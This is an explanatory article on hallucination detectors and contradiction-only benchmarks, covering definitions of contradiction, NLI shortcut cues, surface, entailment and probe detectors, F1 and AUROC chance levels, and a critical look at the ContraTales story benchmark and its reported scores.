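# Contradiction-only benchmarks for hallucination detectors, and how to keep shortcut cues out of them

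## What detectors are asked to do, and what counts as a contradiction

Language models often work from a text: they summarise an article, answer a question from a retrieved document, or continue a story. Sometimes the output makes a claim that the text does not support. Researchers call this a hallucination, or a contextual hallucination when they want to stress that the claim is judged against the text rather than against facts about the world. A hallucination detector takes the text (the source) and a statement, and scores how likely the statement is to be unfaithful to the source. To compare detectors, researchers build benchmarks, which are collections of sources and statements with known labels. Some benchmarks contain only one kind of error, statements that contradict their source.

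Take a short source:

> Marta runs the village bakery. Her husband died last spring. She opens at six from Monday to Saturday and stays closed on Sunday.

And three statements about it:

- Marta's bakery does not open on Sunday.
- Marta learned to bake in Lyon.
- Marta and her husband now open the bakery together at six.

The sentence about Sunday follows from the source, so it is faithful. The sentence about Lyon adds a novel detail, which is a claim that the source neither supports nor rules out and that may well be true. The sentence about the husband is a contradiction because, given the ordinary knowledge that a dead person cannot open a bakery, it cannot be true if the source is true. The fact it contradicts, the husband's death, is the constraint. A good detector gives the Sunday sentence a low score and the other two high scores.

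### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The standard names for the two errors come from research on summarisation. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither support nor refute it. Its example of an intrinsic hallucination is a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article gives 2019. Its extrinsic example is a summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not mention.

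In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) instead sorted errors by where the material came from. One summary calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article neither confirms nor contradicts this, but they count the error as intrinsic because the summary combined terms from the article. Another summary calls Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith". They count "Nigel" as extrinsic because that name is not in the article, even though the article gives a different one. By the same rule, the wrong Ebola date would be extrinsic if "2021" does not appear in the source.

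Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) changed the definitions again in *HalluLens*. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input, which includes claims the input merely fails to support, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) reserves "extrinsic" for added claims that no accessible source can verify. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, use a single class, "context inconsistency", for claims that conflict with the source and claims the source doesn't support.

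The word "intrinsic" in a dataset's description is not enough to tell whether its items contradict their sources. "Contradiction" and "novel detail" are safer terms because they describe how a statement relates to its source, without specifying where its words came from. A contradiction can contain a word that is not in the source, such as "2021".

### How unlikely is a contradiction?

In logic, two sentences contradict each other if no possible situation makes both true. This definition is too strict for language processing. In *Finding Contradictions in Text* (2008), Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Anna Rafferty and Christopher Manning proposed that two texts are contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. They repeat this definition in a companion paper, *Identifying Conflicting Information in Texts*. De Marneffe's longer, single-author version, *Finding contradictions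 in text*, justifies the looser definition by noting that readers take "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" as incompatible, although each could have sold the other a boat.

Their types of contradiction show how broad the definition is. The table gives a shortened example of each type and the number of cases their system caught in a test set from the Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, an early series of competitions on inference between texts.

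| Type | Source | Contradicting statement | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Juries and not judges must impose a death sentence. | Only judges can impose the death sentence. | 3 of 5 |
| Antonym | Capital punishment is a catalyst for crime. | It is a deterrent to crime. | 3 of 7 |
| Number | The explosion in Qana killed more than 50 civilians. | An investigation found 28 confirmed dead thus far. | 2 of 7 |
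| Structure (who did what to whom) | Santer succeeded Delors as president of the Commission. | Delors succeeded Santer. | 4 of 19 |
| Factive or modal wording | The bombers had not managed to enter the embassy. | The bombers entered the embassy. | 1 of 10 |
| Word choice | The commission said Judy Sgro did nothing wrong. | The commission accuses Judy Sgro. | 0 of 12 |
| World knowledge | Microsoft Israel, an early foreign branch, dates from 1989. | Microsoft dates from 1989. | 1 of 12 |

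The counts are tiny and the system is long obsolete, but the pattern fits the paper's division of contradictions into easier and harder types. The paper classes negation, antonyms and numbers as comparatively easy, since a program can often spot the mismatch without understanding the whole sentence. The remaining types need a more exact model of what the sentences mean.

Several rows of the table would fail the strict test. A running count of 28 confirmed dead is compatible with a final toll above 50. Two people can succeed each other in the same office, as Grover Cleveland and Benjamin Harrison did in the White House. A company can open a foreign branch in the year it is founded. These pairs conflict only for a reader who knows what is typical of death tolls, presidencies and companies.

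S stands for the source, H for the statement and K for background knowledge. In a strict contradiction, S and H cannot both hold. In a contradiction that needs common knowledge, S and H can both hold, but S, H and K together cannot, or almost never do. The bakery example is of the second kind, because K includes the premise that dead people do not go to work. Many items in ContraTales, a benchmark of short stories, are also of the second kind. The ContraTales paper calls its contradictions "purely logical" and illustrates them with a bald character on his way to a haircut.

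Because K is never written down, annotators need a rule for how much to include in it. De Marneffe told her annotators to imagine that the two passages came from separate documents from the same time, and to ask whether it was very unlikely that both could be true. They had to be able to name the basis of the conflict, but they did not have to show that the texts were impossible to reconcile. In one pair, the text reports that two murdered men were found in August 1991, and the statement says that one of them died in 1989. A body might conceivably lie undiscovered for that long, but de Marneffe judged this implausible enough for a man with a secretary that she called the pair a contradiction.

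The two passages must also concern the same event. A statement that more than 2,000 people died in the Johnstown Flood does not contradict a statement that 100 or more died in a ferry sinking, because the two describe different disasters. De Marneffe's annotators assumed that matching noun phrases referred to the same thing unless there was evidence otherwise. Using such rules, her team and assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, labelled the same test set separately and reached an agreement of 0.81 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement, but individual labels may still be disputed.

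Contradiction is also symmetric, meaning that if one text contradicts another, the second contradicts the first. Support is not symmetric, since "Marta's bakery does not open on Sunday" follows from the source but the source does not follow from it. Language models' verdicts do not always reflect the symmetry of contradiction. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that swapping the two sentences in contradictory pairs changed models' verdicts in about one case in ten.

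### Natural language inference and the problem of shortcuts

The three statements about the bakery correspond to the three labels of an older task, natural language inference (NLI). A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). If the source is the premise and the statement is the hypothesis, a faithful statement corresponds to entailment and a novel detail corresponds roughly to neutral. A hallucination detector usually has to treat both neutral and contradictory statements as unfaithful.

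Entailment in natural language inference (NLI) is looser than in logic. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) describes a valid deduction as one in which every interpretation that satisfies the premises also satisfies the conclusion. NLI labels depend instead on what a sensible reader would infer. The prompt in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) accordingly defines the labels by likelihood, with a contradictory hypothesis being "most likely false given the premise".

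Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built the dataset that made the task popular, the 570,152-pair Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), and described it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They hired about 2,500 people through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, puppies chasing a stick as the possible one, and pets sitting on a couch as the false one.

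The photo was there partly to establish that both sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they describe one boat, but are neutral if they describe two. Neither assumption works for every pair. If annotators never assume a common event, only sweeping generalisations can contradict each other. If they always assume one, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts a sentence about someone's lunch. SNLI workers took both captions to describe the same scene. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018) points out that such pairs would count as neutral under the conventions of the older RTE sets. The ambiguity was expected to cause problems in MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with many more genres of text, but *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence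 Understanding through Inference* (2017) reports that, after some piloting, agreement was nearly identical to SNLI's.

Annotators still agreed least on the neutral label. When Bowman and colleagues had extra annotators relabel a tenth of SNLI, kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) attributes the disagreement to the category itself, which combines unrelated sentences, sentences that are merely more specific than the premise, and inferences that fail for pragmatic reasons.

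NLI matters for hallucination benchmarks mainly because its datasets turned out to contain shortcut cues, which are features that predict the label without the comparison of statement and source that the task is meant to require. The SNLI workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, and people who set out to write something false tend to use the same few devices. Suppose that, in a large set of bakery stories, the writers of contradictions often used the word "together". A detector could then do well by looking for that word, without comparing the statement with the story. Some cues, like this one, are in the statement alone. Others depend on the source in a superficial way, such as the number of words the two texts share.

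The usual check for cues in the statement is a statement-only baseline, a classifier trained on the statements and their labels without the sources. If the wording doesn't give the label away, the classifier should do no better than chance on new items. On older NLI datasets, such classifiers did much better than chance. *Math Natural Language Inference* reports a related test that replaced the premise in all 279 pairs with one irrelevant theorem. Four recent language models then labeled essentially every hypothesis neutral, which was correct. That is reassuring about those models, but it is a weaker check on the dataset, because a model that has never trained on the dataset has had no chance to learn its quirks.

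### Kinds of detector

Surface comparison is the simplest approach. It counts the words, short phrases or names in the statement that are missing from the source, or compares numerical representations of the two texts. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) includes one such measure, the share of named entities in the statement that do not occur in the source. This share is 0.5 for the Lyon sentence, because the source mentions Marta but not Lyon, and 0 for the other two sentences.

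Entailment models are classifiers trained on NLI data. The detector gives the model the source as a premise and treats a low probability of entailment as a warning. Maynez and colleagues found that such scores tracked human judgements of faithfulness better than ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap between a summary and a reference.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that is given a source and a statement and asked whether the source supports the statement. Liu and colleagues also tested "decision models", which are related models that cost less to run and return a verdict from a fixed set, with a probability, instead of writing text.

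In repeated sampling, the model that wrote the statement answers the same request several times. If the answers disagree, the statement is suspect. The method needs access to that model, or at least a good stand-in, and the extra generations make it slow.

Probes use a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. O'Neill and colleagues give a language model the source followed by the statement, then use a linear probe (a logistic regression trained on labelled examples) to turn the activations at the final full stop into a probability of hallucination. This language model need not be the one that wrote the statement.

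### Two scores and their chance levels

Most results for these detectors are F1 or AUROC scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated statements that the detector flags.

The F1 score a detector gets by chance depends on how many statements are hallucinated and how many it flags. If a share h of the statements is hallucinated and a detector flags a share q of all statements at random, its precision is h and its recall is q, so its F1 is 2hq / (h + q). On a balanced set, where h is 0.5, flagging by coin flip scores 0.50 and flagging every statement scores 0.667. Flagging every statement scores 0.95 on a set with 90% hallucinated items and 0.18 on one with 10%.

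The proportion of hallucinated items in a test set can reverse the ranking of detectors by F1. In the context-inconsistency test of Liu and colleagues, with 943 hallucinated items and 1,732 others, the decision model pplx missed 31.5% of the hallucinations and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the other items. The general-purpose judge gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and raised false alarms on 28.8%. These rates give an F1 of about 0.79 for pplx and 0.76 for gpt-6-sol. On a balanced set with the same error rates, the F1 scores would be about 0.80 for pplx and 0.84 for gpt-6-sol, so gpt-6-sol would rank higher.

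AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this dependence because it uses only the ranking of the scores. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated item a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting half. If two hallucinated items score 0.9 and 0.4 and two faithful ones score 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Whatever the mix of items, identical scores give 0.5, and random scores give 0.5 on average. AUROC does not show where to set the threshold, which anyone using the detector still has to decide.

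A statement-only baseline that has learned nothing could score an F1 of 0.65 on a balanced set by flagging nearly everything. If its AUROC is 0.65 on a large enough balanced set, however, that means the wording of the statements helps predict the labels.

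## Why test contradictions without any new facts

A detector can get a high F1 or AUROC without comparing what the source and the tested text mean if the errors in the test set contain words that the source does not. Many errors do, often because of how researchers make them. For their news items, O'Neill and colleagues told a language model to replace one sentence of a summary with one containing "a made up factual detail" that was missing from the article. For the faithful counterparts, they asked for a sentence with only information taken directly from the article. An invented detail usually needs a new name, place or figure, while a faithful sentence can reuse the article's words. A program that only counts words missing from the article will therefore get many of the labels right.

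Errors that a model makes without being asked to can also add new facts. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, examined 30 items from a set of biographies written by GPT-3 and found that 73% of the errors involved made-up facts absent from the source, such as awards.

On a test set full of new names, a detector can score well by measuring novelty or by comparing meanings, and you can't tell from the score which it is doing. A contradiction-only test can avoid this problem by using errors that reuse the source's own vocabulary. Counting new words then no longer helps, so a high score is better evidence that the detector compares meanings.

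### Three surface detectors

Surface detectors turn novelty into a number. Let y be the statement and X the source. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a unigram is one word, a bigram two and a trigram three. The n-gram novelty of a statement is the share of its n-grams that are absent from the source:

n-gram novelty = (n-grams of y that do not occur in X) / (all n-grams of y)

Entity novelty is the same ratio for named entities, such as people, places and dates:

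entity novelty = (entities in y that do not occur in X) / (all entities in y)

A statement without any entities has no defined value and needs a convention, usually 0.

The third detector relies on an encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences about similar things get embeddings that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. For embeddings u and v it is u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 if they point the same way. The detector compares the statement with each sentence of the source and keeps the best match:

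maximum similarity = the largest value of cos(e(y), e(x)) over all sentences x in X

Here e(y) is the embedding of y. A low maximum counts as a warning, as does high novelty.

O'Neill and colleagues used all three as baselines. They computed n-gram novelty for unigrams, bigrams and trigrams and kept the largest value. They then fitted a logistic regression to each detector's scores, using labelled examples to set the threshold and to determine whether high or low scores should count as suspicious.

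### The clinic that closed in 2012

Take this source:

> The clinic opened in 2012 and closed in 2019. Dr Lee ran it throughout.

"The clinic closed in 2012" contradicts the source, but all five of its words occur there, so its unigram novelty is 0. "Dr Lee managed the clinic for seven years" is faithful, because the clinic was open for seven years and Dr Lee ran it the whole time. Four of its eight words ("managed", "for", "seven" and "years") are new, so its unigram novelty is 0.5. With any threshold between 0 and 0.5, the detector passes the contradiction and flags the faithful statement.

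| Measure | "The clinic closed in 2012" (contradiction) | "Dr Lee managed the clinic for seven years" (faithful) |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram novelty | 0 of 5 = 0 | 4 of 8 = 0.5 |
| Bigram novelty | 1 of 4 = 0.25 | 5 of 7 = 0.71 |
| Trigram novelty | 3 of 3 = 1 | 6 of 6 = 1 |
| Entity novelty | 0 of 1 = 0 | 0 of 1 = 0, or 1 of 2 = 0.5 if "seven years" counts as an entity |

Keeping the largest n-gram value gives 1 for both statements, so that version of the detector can't tell them apart. Maximum similarity is unlikely to do better, because the contradiction repeats most of the first source sentence, while the faithful statement combines the two sentences and closely matches neither. The detector compares the statement with one source sentence at a time, so it never combines the dates with Dr Lee's tenure.

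The example also shows that a contradiction with no new words can still have new n-grams. "The clinic closed in 2019" is faithful and nearly a copy, yet two of its three trigrams are new. In the version with 2012, all three are new. Because a contradiction cannot simply repeat the source, it has to rearrange the words, which creates new trigrams. If the faithful statements in a benchmark stay closer to the source's phrasing than the contradictions do, n-gram novelty can score above chance even though no contradiction contains a new word.

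The opposite imbalance is just as bad. If the contradictions in a benchmark consistently had less new wording than the faithful statements, as in the clinic example, a logistic regression would learn to treat low novelty as the sign of a contradiction, and it would score well without comparing any meanings. So besides keeping new facts out of the errors, a benchmark needs faithful statements with about as much new wording as the contradictions.

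### The same detector on different errors

Sinha shows how much a similarity detector's score can depend on how the errors were produced. The detector combined embedding similarity with an entailment model and a word-level measure. Sinha set its threshold to catch about 95% of the hallucinations in each dataset, then counted how many faithful answers it also flagged. In the first dataset, the errors were answers swapped in from other questions, and the detector flagged no faithful answers. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers and most of them stayed close to the topic, it flagged every faithful answer. In RAGTruth, a set of outputs from several language models, it flagged 88% of the faithful answers.

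A GPT-4o-mini judge flagged only 7% of the faithful answers in HaluEval, but it caught only 67% of the hallucinations. False alarms are easier to avoid at a lower catch rate, so Sinha loosened the similarity detector to the same catch rate and estimated that it would still flag about 78% of the faithful answers. The entailment model also failed on HaluEval when used alone, so the problem is not limited to detectors that count words or compare embeddings. The preprint is the work of one independent researcher, and HaluEval's errors are not all contradictions, but nobody could have predicted the HaluEval result from the perfect score on swapped answers.

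In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) sorted existing test items by how well surface features could predict their labels. They trained a small neural network on six features: the bigrams shared by summary and source, the share of the summary's entities found in the source, embedding similarity, the proportions of new words and new sentences, and the ratio of the two lengths. Items that the network labelled correctly with high confidence were "easy". Items that it labelled incorrectly were "hard", unless its confidence was low.

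All six detectors that Ramprasad and Wallace tested had a lower AUROC on the hard items than on the easy ones. The drop was steep for QuestEval, which asks and answers questions about the two texts, and for SummaC-Conv, an entailment method. A GPT-4o-mini judge and some of the newer trained checkers held up better. Part of the drop may come from bad labels, because a mislabeled item will seem hard when a network reads its surface features correctly. The easy items still matter for benchmark design. Ramprasad and Wallace conclude that even modern benchmarks include trivial errors that shallow measures can catch.

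They also found that adding an empty phrase to summaries raised the scores given by four of the detectors. Appending "the document discusses" or a sentence saying the summary was accurate raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting a real error did. A detector that compared the claims in the two texts should not respond to such additions.

Thresholds based on novelty also transfer poorly to other datasets. When O'Neill and colleagues trained their n-gram detector on news summaries from CNN/Daily Mail, its F1 was 0.78 on that dataset and 0.42 on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. On a balanced set, flagging every statement would give an F1 of 0.667.

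### Negations, swapped roles and changed numbers

The clinic example is invented, but several studies have measured how encoders handle the same kind of edit. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) started with pairs of paraphrases, such as "The snake bites the tiger" and "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent". A program converted one sentence of each pair into a graph of who does what to whom, changed one element of the graph and turned the result back into a sentence. In this example, it produced "The tiger bites the snake". An encoder passes if it places the original sentence closer to its paraphrase than to the altered sentence.

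To make sure the meaning had changed, they kept only altered sentences that an entailment model classed as contradictions with more than 90% confidence. Two annotators then checked 200 pairs, and each found that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them. Across 29 encoders, the altered sentence was at least as close to the original as the paraphrase was in 31% of cases for antonyms, 29% for negations and 21% for swapped roles. Random guessing would give 50%, so the encoders detect some of the change.

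The encoders' scores depended heavily on the wording of the paraphrase. In one of the study's two collections, paraphrases shared most of their words, with an average word-overlap similarity of 0.9. In the other, which ChatGPT wrote, the average was 0.4. LaBSE, the best encoder on the first collection, scored 0.97 there and 0.54 on the second, where 0.5 is chance. An older encoder, komninos, fell from 0.89 to 0.34, below chance. The best encoder overall, sentence-t5-large, fell only from 0.95 to 0.80. Many encoders rate a false statement as closer to the original than a true one when the false one keeps the original's words and the true one doesn't, as the word count did in the clinic example.

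Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, looked only at negation. For the test sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", the encoder bge-base-en-v1.5 gave a similarity of 0.88 to a near-paraphrase about a polar bear study and 0.96 to the sentence's own negation. Over the whole dataset, averaged across encoders, a sentence was closer to its negation than to a roughly similar sentence in 52% of cases. That comparison is a slightly unfair test, since people had judged that the roughly similar sentences differed in some important information. When the comparison was with near-paraphrases, the negation was still at least as close in 23% of cases.

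Length can make matters worse, because a "not" has little effect on the similarity score of a long sentence. In an example about grant funding, *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 after a harmless change from "may be" to "may very well be", and 0.98 after a negation.

Numbers are even harder for encoders. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave Investor Alice a 20% stake and the other gave her 5%. An encoder should place the right answer closer to the question. Averaged over 13 encoders and many number formats, the right answer was closer 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Text-embedding-3-small, the encoder that O'Neill and colleagues used for their similarity baseline, scored 52.7%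 on the original questions. Accuracy was at chance for four-digit numbers, which are the same length as years, although the questions did not involve dates.

This task requires more than detecting contradictions does. To choose between 20% and 5%, the encoder has to represent which is larger than 15%, whereas "closed in 2012" conflicts with "closed in 2019" simply because the years differ. The result is evidence that encoders represent numbers poorly, but only indirect evidence of how often they would miss a changed date.

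The fault may lie more in the similarity score than in the embedding. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that the text embeddings of models that match images to captions contain a consistent signal for "not", but that the models' method of comparing embeddings doesn't use it. Cao made encoders more sensitive to negation by giving more weight to some of the numbers in each embedding, without any retraining. A detector that learns from the whole embedding might therefore succeed where cosine similarity fails, so it has to be tested separately.

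Detectors that read both texts can make the opposite mistake with negation. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language-model judges wrongly flagged true statements significantly more often when the statements contained a negation. Ramprasad and Wallace found a similar problem in two trained checkers, whose scores often fell when a summary was reworded to include "not" without changing its meaning. A benchmark that made all its contradictions by adding "not" and left its faithful statements unchanged would reward detectors for flagging negation.

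### What a contradiction-only test leaves out

The main objection to contradiction-only testing is that it covers only half of a detector's job. Two detectors could use the same entailment model, with one flagging statements that have a high probability of contradiction and the other flagging statements that have a low probability of entailment. Both can do well on contradictions, but the first would not flag a novel detail such as "Marta learned to bake in Lyon". It could get the top score on a contradiction-only benchmark and still miss every invented quotation, award and address that did not contradict the source.

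The table sets out how three idealised detectors would behave.

| What the detector flags | Contradiction in the source's own words | Novel detail | Faithful statement in new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | Misses it | Catches it | Raises a false alarm |
| Conflict with the source | Catches it | Misses it | Passes it |
| Lack of support in the source | Catches it | Catches it | Passes it |

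Only the detector that looks for lack of support gets everything right. Contradictions and reworded faithful statements are enough to show that the word counter fails, but telling the other two detectors apart requires novel details.

O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, writing that they have not tested their method on hallucinations that add unverifiable information from outside the source. However, the instructions for their news items called for details that could not be inferred from the article, so many of those items probably are novel details, though they are not called that. Their contradiction benchmark, ContraTales, excludes such items by design.

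A related objection is that other kinds of hallucination need benchmarks more. Bang and colleagues argue that hallucinations that conflict with the input are "generally easily verifiable", because they can be checked against that input. Extrinsic hallucinations, which they judge against a model's training data, are harder to verify because the evidence could be anywhere in that data, and they say that no existing benchmark measures these adequately. Their new tasks therefore ask models questions without giving them a source. One task asks about things that don't exist, such as an invented bookshop in Hong Kong, to see whether the model declines to answer. They also want benchmarks to represent real uses across many topics and tasks, which a set containing a single type of error is not designed to do.

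They may be right about where new benchmarks are most needed. But the gap they describe is mostly in tasks with no source text, and their new tasks test the models that write answers, not the detectors that check them. "Easily verifiable" also means that the evidence is at hand, but the check can still be hard for a program. Anyone can see within seconds that the clinic did not close in 2012, yet unigram novelty gives a perfect score to the claim that it did.

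The better reply to both objections is that a contradiction-only benchmark is a stress test of one ability. Its score should be reported alongside scores on novel details and on errors from real use, because averaging them would hide the differences that the separate tests are meant to find. How much weight the contradiction score deserves depends partly on how often models contradict their sources unprompted.

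Those differences can be large enough to change which detector looks best. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) compared a detector that uses only a model's word-by-word probabilities with Lettuce, a classifier that reads the text itself. The probability-based detector had its clearest advantage on reasoning tasks, "where surface-form cues are scarce", while Lettuce was stronger on RAGTruth. The comparison provides little evidence about contradictions, because Lettuce had been trained on RAGTruth and the reasoning errors were slips in arithmetic and logic rather than contradictions of a document. But it does show why detectors should not be ranked on one type of error using results from another.

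Ramprasad and Wallace recommend pairing each source with several versions of a summary, including corrected ones and harmless rewordings. The same approach would suit contradictions and novel details, with both kinds of error written for each source. If a detector catches the invented detail but misses the contradiction, it is probably responding to novelty. If it does the reverse, it is probably checking only for conflict.

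## ContraTales: how it was built and what detectors scored

ContraTales is a set of short stories, each with one ending that fits the story and one that contradicts it. O'Neill and colleagues released it in 2025 with a detector that had scored almost perfectly on news summaries containing invented details. Their detector did clearly worse on ContraTales. Several simpler detectors probably did no better than a program that calls every ending a hallucination.

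### One constraint and two endings

Every story opens with a sentence stating a constraint, such as that a character is bald or has an allergy. The next sentences describe an ordinary day and avoid the constraint. This opening is usually seven to ten sentences long. The consistent ending respects the constraint, and the contradictory ending breaks it in a sentence of similar structure and tone.

The table shows two of the four stories printed in the paper, with the middle sentences summarised.

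| | Jack | Sarah |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Jack had been bald for 10 years. | Sarah was allergic to peanuts. |
| Middle of the story | He waters his herbs, cycles, sits in the park, volunteers and plans to visit a new soap shop. | She goes hiking with a friend, takes out a granola bar and reaches a picnic table before dusk. |
| Consistent ending | Jack was going to the barber shop to get scalp oil. | Sarah refused the PB&J sandwich her friend offered. |
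| Contradictory ending | Jack was going to the barber shop to get a haircut. | Sarah ate the PB&J sandwich her friend offered. |

Nothing in the middle of Jack's story concerns hair, so a detector has to connect the ending with the first sentence. It also needs some background knowledge. Spotting the contradiction in Sarah's story requires knowing that a PB&J sandwich contains peanut butter.

One of the other printed items is doubtful. Laura doesn't own a smartphone, and in the contradictory ending she reserves a table by text, which she could do on an older mobile phone. O'Neill and colleagues describe no human check of the labels, so nobody knows how many such items the set contains. Each one lowers the score a good detector can reach.

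The paper gives two accounts of who wrote the stories. According to the appendix, o4-mini, an OpenAI model, received instructions and five examples picked at random from 24 existing stories, and wrote new ones in the same format. According to the main text, Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote the openings and o4-mini then added the endings. Claude Opus may have written only the 24 examples, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The difference matters for shortcut cues, because a model that writes a whole story at once can plan the scene around the contradiction. In both accounts, o4-mini knew the intended label of each ending.

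The size of the set is also unclear. The paper reports 2,000 examples and defines an example as an opening with both endings, which would make 4,000 labelled endings, but elsewhere "examples" could mean single endings. If the test includes both endings of every story, half of its items are contradictions, but the paper doesn't state the balance.

### The observer and its probe

O'Neill and colleagues' linear probe uses a language model that they call an observer because it did not write the text. The observer processes the story and one ending in a single pass. They also call it frozen because training the detector does not change its weights.

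A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer of the model adds to that list in turn. A token's list can draw on that token and earlier ones, but never on later ones. At the final full stop, the list can therefore reflect the whole story and the whole ending. The linear probe turns that list into a probability:

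p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations at the final full stop in one chosen layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. If w · h + b is 2, the probability of hallucination is 0.88. At 0 it is 0.5, and at −2 it is 0.12. The probe flags an ending when the sum is above 0. The "single direction" of the paper's title is w, a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

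They found w and b by training the probe on labelled endings, with a penalty on large weights. They divided the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. They used the same procedure for the simpler detectors.

The ContraTales probe therefore learned from ContraTales endings. Probes trained on one news dataset did well on the other. Jayasekara, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) report an F1 above 0.90 for this transfer in *Do transformers notice their own mistakes?*, a company post about the same research. They do not report testing a news-trained probe on ContraTales. That experiment would be useful because a news-trained probe could not have learned the patterns in o4-mini's story endings. It would also test whether one direction covers both invented details and contradictions.

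Using only the full stop may also have lowered the probe's accuracy. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained observer probes on answers written from retrieved documents. Averaging the activations over the whole answer gave an AUROC at least 0.10 higher than using the second-to-last token, with the best layer chosen for each method. The gain could be smaller for one-sentence endings, and they did not test the last token. A probe trained on full activations almost memorised its 15,090 training answers, and compressing each activation to 512 numbers raised the AUROC on new answers by 0.03 to 0.10. ContraTales has far fewer examples, so overfitting may also have lowered its probe's accuracy.

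### F1 scores next to trivial rules

On news, the probe's F1 was 0.97 for XSum and 0.99 for CNN/Daily Mail. The nearest competitor, an attention-based detector called Lookback Lens, was 5 to 8 points behind. The table gives the results on ContraTales, with two trivial rules added in italics. The rules' scores assume that half of the endings are contradictions.

| Detector or rule | F1 on ContraTales |
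|---|---|
| Linear probe, Gemma-2-27B as observer | 0.84 |
| Linear probe in the main comparison | 0.75 ± 0.04 |
| *Flag every ending* | 0.67 |
| Word overlap | 0.66 |
| Entity check | 0.55 |
| *Flag by coin toss* | 0.50 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.48 ± 0.11 |

O'Neill and colleagues emphasise that the probe beat these detectors by 9 to 27 points. But the upper end of that range means little, because a useless detector can score anywhere up to 0.67 on a balanced set, depending on how many endings it flags. Flagging every ending, which scores 0.67, is a better comparison. The probe's 0.75 is about 8 points above that, and its 0.84 with the larger observer is about 17 points above.

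Detectors with quite different error rates can also have an F1 of 0.75. On a balanced set, a detector would get that score by catching 75% of the contradictions and wrongly flagging 25% of the consistent endings, or by catching 90% and wrongly flagging half. AUROC would help show how well the probe ranks the endings, but the paper reports only F1.

The paper's figures for the probe also vary. Gemma-2-9B's best score in the comparison of layers is 0.70, but its starting score in a later experiment is 0.75. At 0.70, the probe would beat flagging everything by only about 3 points. The result for Gemma-2-27B is harder to dismiss as noise.

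O'Neill and colleagues suggest that novelty is less useful on ContraTales because contradictions often reuse names and three-word sequences from the source. The shortened stories printed in the paper suggest a different reason. None of the eight endings shares a three-word sequence with its story, so trigram novelty is 1 for all eight. The word-overlap detector uses the largest of its three n-gram values as its feature, so that feature is also 1 for all eight. If most of the dataset is similar, the feature will barely vary, and the logistic regression will tend to give every ending the same label.

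Both kinds of ending appear to be equally new by this measure, which is good for the balance of the set. It also makes the experiment a weak test of word-level detectors. A detector that looked at single words, or learned which words were typical of each label, could have scored higher.

### Why Lookback Lens may have failed

Lookback Lens was the strongest of the simpler detectors on news but the weakest of those with a stated score on ContraTales. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a model is more likely to hallucinate when it attends to its own recent output at the expense of the source. A language model uses attention to take information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among those tokens.

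For one head at one point in the output, let A(source) be the average weight on a source token and A(new) the average weight on a token of the output so far. The lookback ratio is:

LR = A(source) / (A(source) + A(new))

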